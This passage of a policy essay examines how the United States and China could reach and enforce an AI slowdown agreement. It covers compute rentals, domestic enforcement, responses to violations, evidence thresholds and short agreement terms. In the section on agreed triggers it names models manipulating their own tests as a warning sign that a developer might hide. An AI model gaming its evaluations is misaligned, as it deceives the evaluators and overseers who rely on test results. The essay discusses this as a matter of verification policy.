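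AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* would limit the risk by tying the quality of exported chips to the best that China can make itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage. The quantity exported also matters, because Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, each about as fast as an H100. ChinaTalk estimates that in October 2026 China had about a million H100-equivalents of its own design and rented almost another million abroad, while the United States had over 30 million. Filling the orders would reduce the American total from about 15 times China's to less than eight times.

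Rented compute would be a better reward than delivered chips, because the owner can switch it off in a day. It matters to Chinese developers; for example, an American expert interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on American servers in Thailand. Under the rental policy in Rhodium Group's study, American cloud companies would know how many chips each Chinese customer was using, and China would risk losing access to all those chips if it cheated elsewhere.

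McGuire predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing to Northern Virginia because the November rule does not apply there. This is a loophole in a policy of maximum pressure, but it would be useful in a bargain because American courts could reach the machines. In the meantime, though, the rented chips would help China improve its models. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as determined to rely on its own chips, and the threat to switch off American ones will lose force as Beijing succeeds.

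### Waiting for a disaster

The last strategy is to wait until an AI accident frightens both governments, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow before the agreements of 1963. China would have to believe that a similar accident could happen there and that American restraint would help prevent it.

American and Chinese leaders agreed on a dialogue about AI two months after the attack on Hugging Face. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how prominent AI had become at that month's summit and at the United Nations. However, China had already announced talks in May, so the attack can have done little more than speed them up.

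Beijing might not draw the lesson Americans expect from a larger shock. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts how its author told someone in Beijing that the Missile Crisis had gradually led to nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." If American agents caused a disaster in China, Beijing might respond by racing harder. McGuire rejects waiting because American security would then depend on a catastrophe bad enough to change China's priorities. The first serious accident could also be too severe for anyone to recover from.

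Governments can still prepare to use a shock without hoping for one. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States should develop verification technology and plan for diplomacy now, while extending its lead to gain leverage. These preparations would be useful under any of the four strategies.

The United States may also need a deal less than these strategies assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. The article concludes that an American slowdown would slow China too, so the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing the lead, even if China agreed to nothing.

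### Making companies obey

An American signature on an agreement might not bind American companies at all, although critics say that an agreement would bind them by law and leave Chinese companies free. Unless a treaty operates directly as domestic law, Congress has to pass a statute before courts can enforce it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008. A president's informal understanding with Xi has even less legal force.

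The Trump administration's main agreement with AI companies is also voluntary. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page accord stating that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The accord's only firm promise about safety standards is that the companies will meet regularly to discuss them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements the US government negotiates to make foreign investments safe. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

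American companies cannot safely agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrict output together, and a court might treat a joint slowdown as a violation even if its purpose was safety. A statute requiring every company to slow down would remove most of this risk, because the companies would be following the law rather than a private agreement.

The US government can act quickly when an existing power covers the case. According to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and took it offline by Friday, after a private letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access. But the letter concerned foreign users, and the same power might not cover a training run for a company's own use.

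Courts could also take some of these powers away. According to the expert in the Hindustan Times, the Commerce Department's own lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that it lacked the authority that the November rule on rented compute relies on. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the same subject in January. A statute would be harder than a rule for a court to strike down or a future president to reverse.

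American officials do not always use their powers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. The department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in late November, months after other officials began pressing for action.

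The Chinese government can probably control its companies more easily than the US government can control its own. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that China could easily use its existing pre-release review of models for safety, and that the authorities are starting to require developers to keep their most capable models closed. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) gives examples of harsher methods. The authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators. After these cases, a Chinese executive is unlikely to defy a direct order to stop a training run.

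Beijing has less control over lower levels of government. During China's campaign against air pollution in the mid-2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A provincial government that was proud of its AI company might hide chips in the same way. The United States would then face a violation that Chinese leaders had not ordered and might not know about.

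| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| How the government could stop a training run | New statute, or existing powers that may not cover training | Order from regulators or the party |
| Likely speed | Days under existing powers, months or years for a statute | Days, if the leadership cares |
| Who could get in the way | Courts, Congress, lobbyists, the next president | Local officials, quietly |
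| Who would expose a company | Staff, journalists, regulators | Regulators and party officials |
| Who would expose the government | Journalists, Congress and leakers, though less often for classified work | Almost nobody inside the country |

The critics are therefore wrong to doubt that Beijing could make DeepSeek obey an agreement. They are partly right to doubt its willingness, because no Chinese court or newspaper could force the government itself to comply. Wang explains that the government has dismantled the independent organisations that might turn private worries about AI into public pressure. In a survey she cites, 69% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, though she warns against taking opinions expressed under censorship at face value. Chinese leaders would face little public pressure either to keep an agreement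 or to abandon it.

Beijing's existing requirements for its companies give some idea of how willing it is to enforce an agreement at home. The Korea Times cites figures from Concordia AI showing that Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, though the government could have ordered the other five to do so.

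Negotiators could ask both governments to show that they are willing to enforce the agreement before any limits take effect. Congress would pass the necessary statute, and China would publish a binding rule with penalties. Each government would then have to show that it had inspected its own companies, including at least one with strong political connections.

### What happens after detection

In September, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, rejected a joint slowdown because "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Verification would not be enough by itself. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that a government thinking of cheating fears the response to being caught, rather than being caught itself. He worried that democratic leaders would prefer to doubt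 ambiguous evidence, because accepting it would mean admitting that their treaty had failed and asking voters to pay for new weapons.

A credible response to a Chinese violation has to include something that China would lose, such as rented American compute. If the United States only resumed whatever it had stopped, it would limit the damage but barely punish China, which would return to the race it would have faced without an agreement and keep whatever it gained in the meantime. In the earlier payoff example, removing the penalty for detected cheating raised the chance of detection needed to deter China from 40% to 67%.

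A penalty would probably hurt the United States too. China might restrict rare earths again, and Nvidia would lose sales. A president about to meet Xi might also prefer to delay the penalty. The administration's decision to pause technology restrictions before a summit shows how strong the temptation to delay can be, even when nobody has broken an agreement.

Responses to violations can work if a government keeps them up. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States refused to complete a new nuclear arms treaty until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to demolish the radar. They had never finished building it, so the six-year delay did little harm, whereas a secretly trained model would have been in use the whole time.

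Making the response to a violation automatic can strengthen a government's will to act. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint by one of the parties would bring United Nations sanctions back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. Congress could similarly order that China's access to American compute end on a fixed date unless the president certified that China was complying.

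### From suspicion to suspension

An automatic response needs a standard of evidence, because false alarms are likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China is violating an agreement, and monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of cases with a violation and 10% of cases without one. After one alarm, the chance of a violation is only 47%. A second alarm from an independent source raises it to 88%, and a third to 98%.

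If the United States left the agreement after one alarm, it would be wrong about half the time. If it waited for near-certainty, a secret training run might finish first. The solution is to begin with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, and to set deadlines so that consultation cannot become a way of gaining time. A schedule for an agreement on training runs might look like this:

| Evidence | Response | Deadline |
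|---|---|---|
| One unexplained sign, such as missing chips | Confidential question and request for a visit | Answer within 7 days |
| No good answer, or a second independent sign | Suspension of the matching limit, while everything else continues | Day 14 |
| Strong evidence from several sources | Loss of rented compute and publication of the evidence | Day 30 |
| No correction | Withdrawal | Day 60 |

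Under a matched suspension, the United States would resume only what it suspects China of doing. If China appeared to have trained a model at twice the agreed limit, American companies could do the same. If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, China could then do a training run of equal size. A matched suspension is easier to justify than leaving the whole agreement. It also has an advantage over demanding that China delete the forbidden model, because nobody could be sure that China had deleted every copy.

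If one country seriously breaches an agreement between two countries, the law of treaties entitles the other to suspend all or part of it, or to end it. A judge would not normally rule on whether a breach had happened, so a government alleging one would have to convince its own public, its allies and ideally some officials on the other side. American agencies should therefore decide, before the United States signs, which satellite pictures and intercepted messages they would be willing to reveal.

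Agreed triggers can avoid some arguments about guilt. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments choose warning signs in advance. If these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Examples of these signs include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, and unusual increases in compute use.

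A trigger of this kind would apply even if nobody had broken a rule, so neither government would have to accuse the other. But some signs are much easier to check than others. Inspectors could measure a jump in compute with power meters, while perhaps only the developer would notice that a model had begun to manipulate its tests. If reporting this forced the company to pause, it would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Doing that for the signs that are harder to check would probably require independent evaluators inside the companies.

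### Short agreements and quick exits

The terms of an agreement can limit what a government loses when detection fails. Suppose both countries stop advancing their models and China cheats from the first day. The United States then loses up to a month of its lead for each month until it detects the cheating, suspends its own restraint and gets its developers back to full speed:

| Agreement | Detection | Consultation or notice | Restart | Greatest loss |
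|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, with three months' notice to leave | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| Five years, with suspension after one month | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 8 months |
| The same, with better monitoring | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 5 months |
| Four months, not renewed | Never | None | 1 month | 5 months |

A four-month agreement with no way to detect cheating limits the loss as much as a five-year agreement with good monitoring, but only if the United States lets it expire. If American officials renewed it each time because they had found nothing wrong, 15 short agreements would give a cheat the same five years as one long one. Renewal should therefore depend on positive evidence of compliance, such as completed inspections and a chip count with no discrepancies. If China blocked an inspection, the agreement would lapse without anyone having to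 prove a violation.

Under a short agreement, China would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, especially in the last few weeks before expiry. Each renewal would also give both governments a chance to demand something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. Starting with a term of a few months and lengthening it after each successful inspection would reduce these problems while keeping the first losses small. The incident channel should have no expiry date, since the two governments would need it most after the limits had collapsed.

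A quick exit also depends on being ready to resume training, so American and Chinese companies would have to keep their chips, staff and data prepared for the next large run. This would protect each country if the other cheated, but it would also let either one cheat faster. The two governments could require a few days' public notice before any restart, which would do an honest country almost no harm and give the other time to start its own run.
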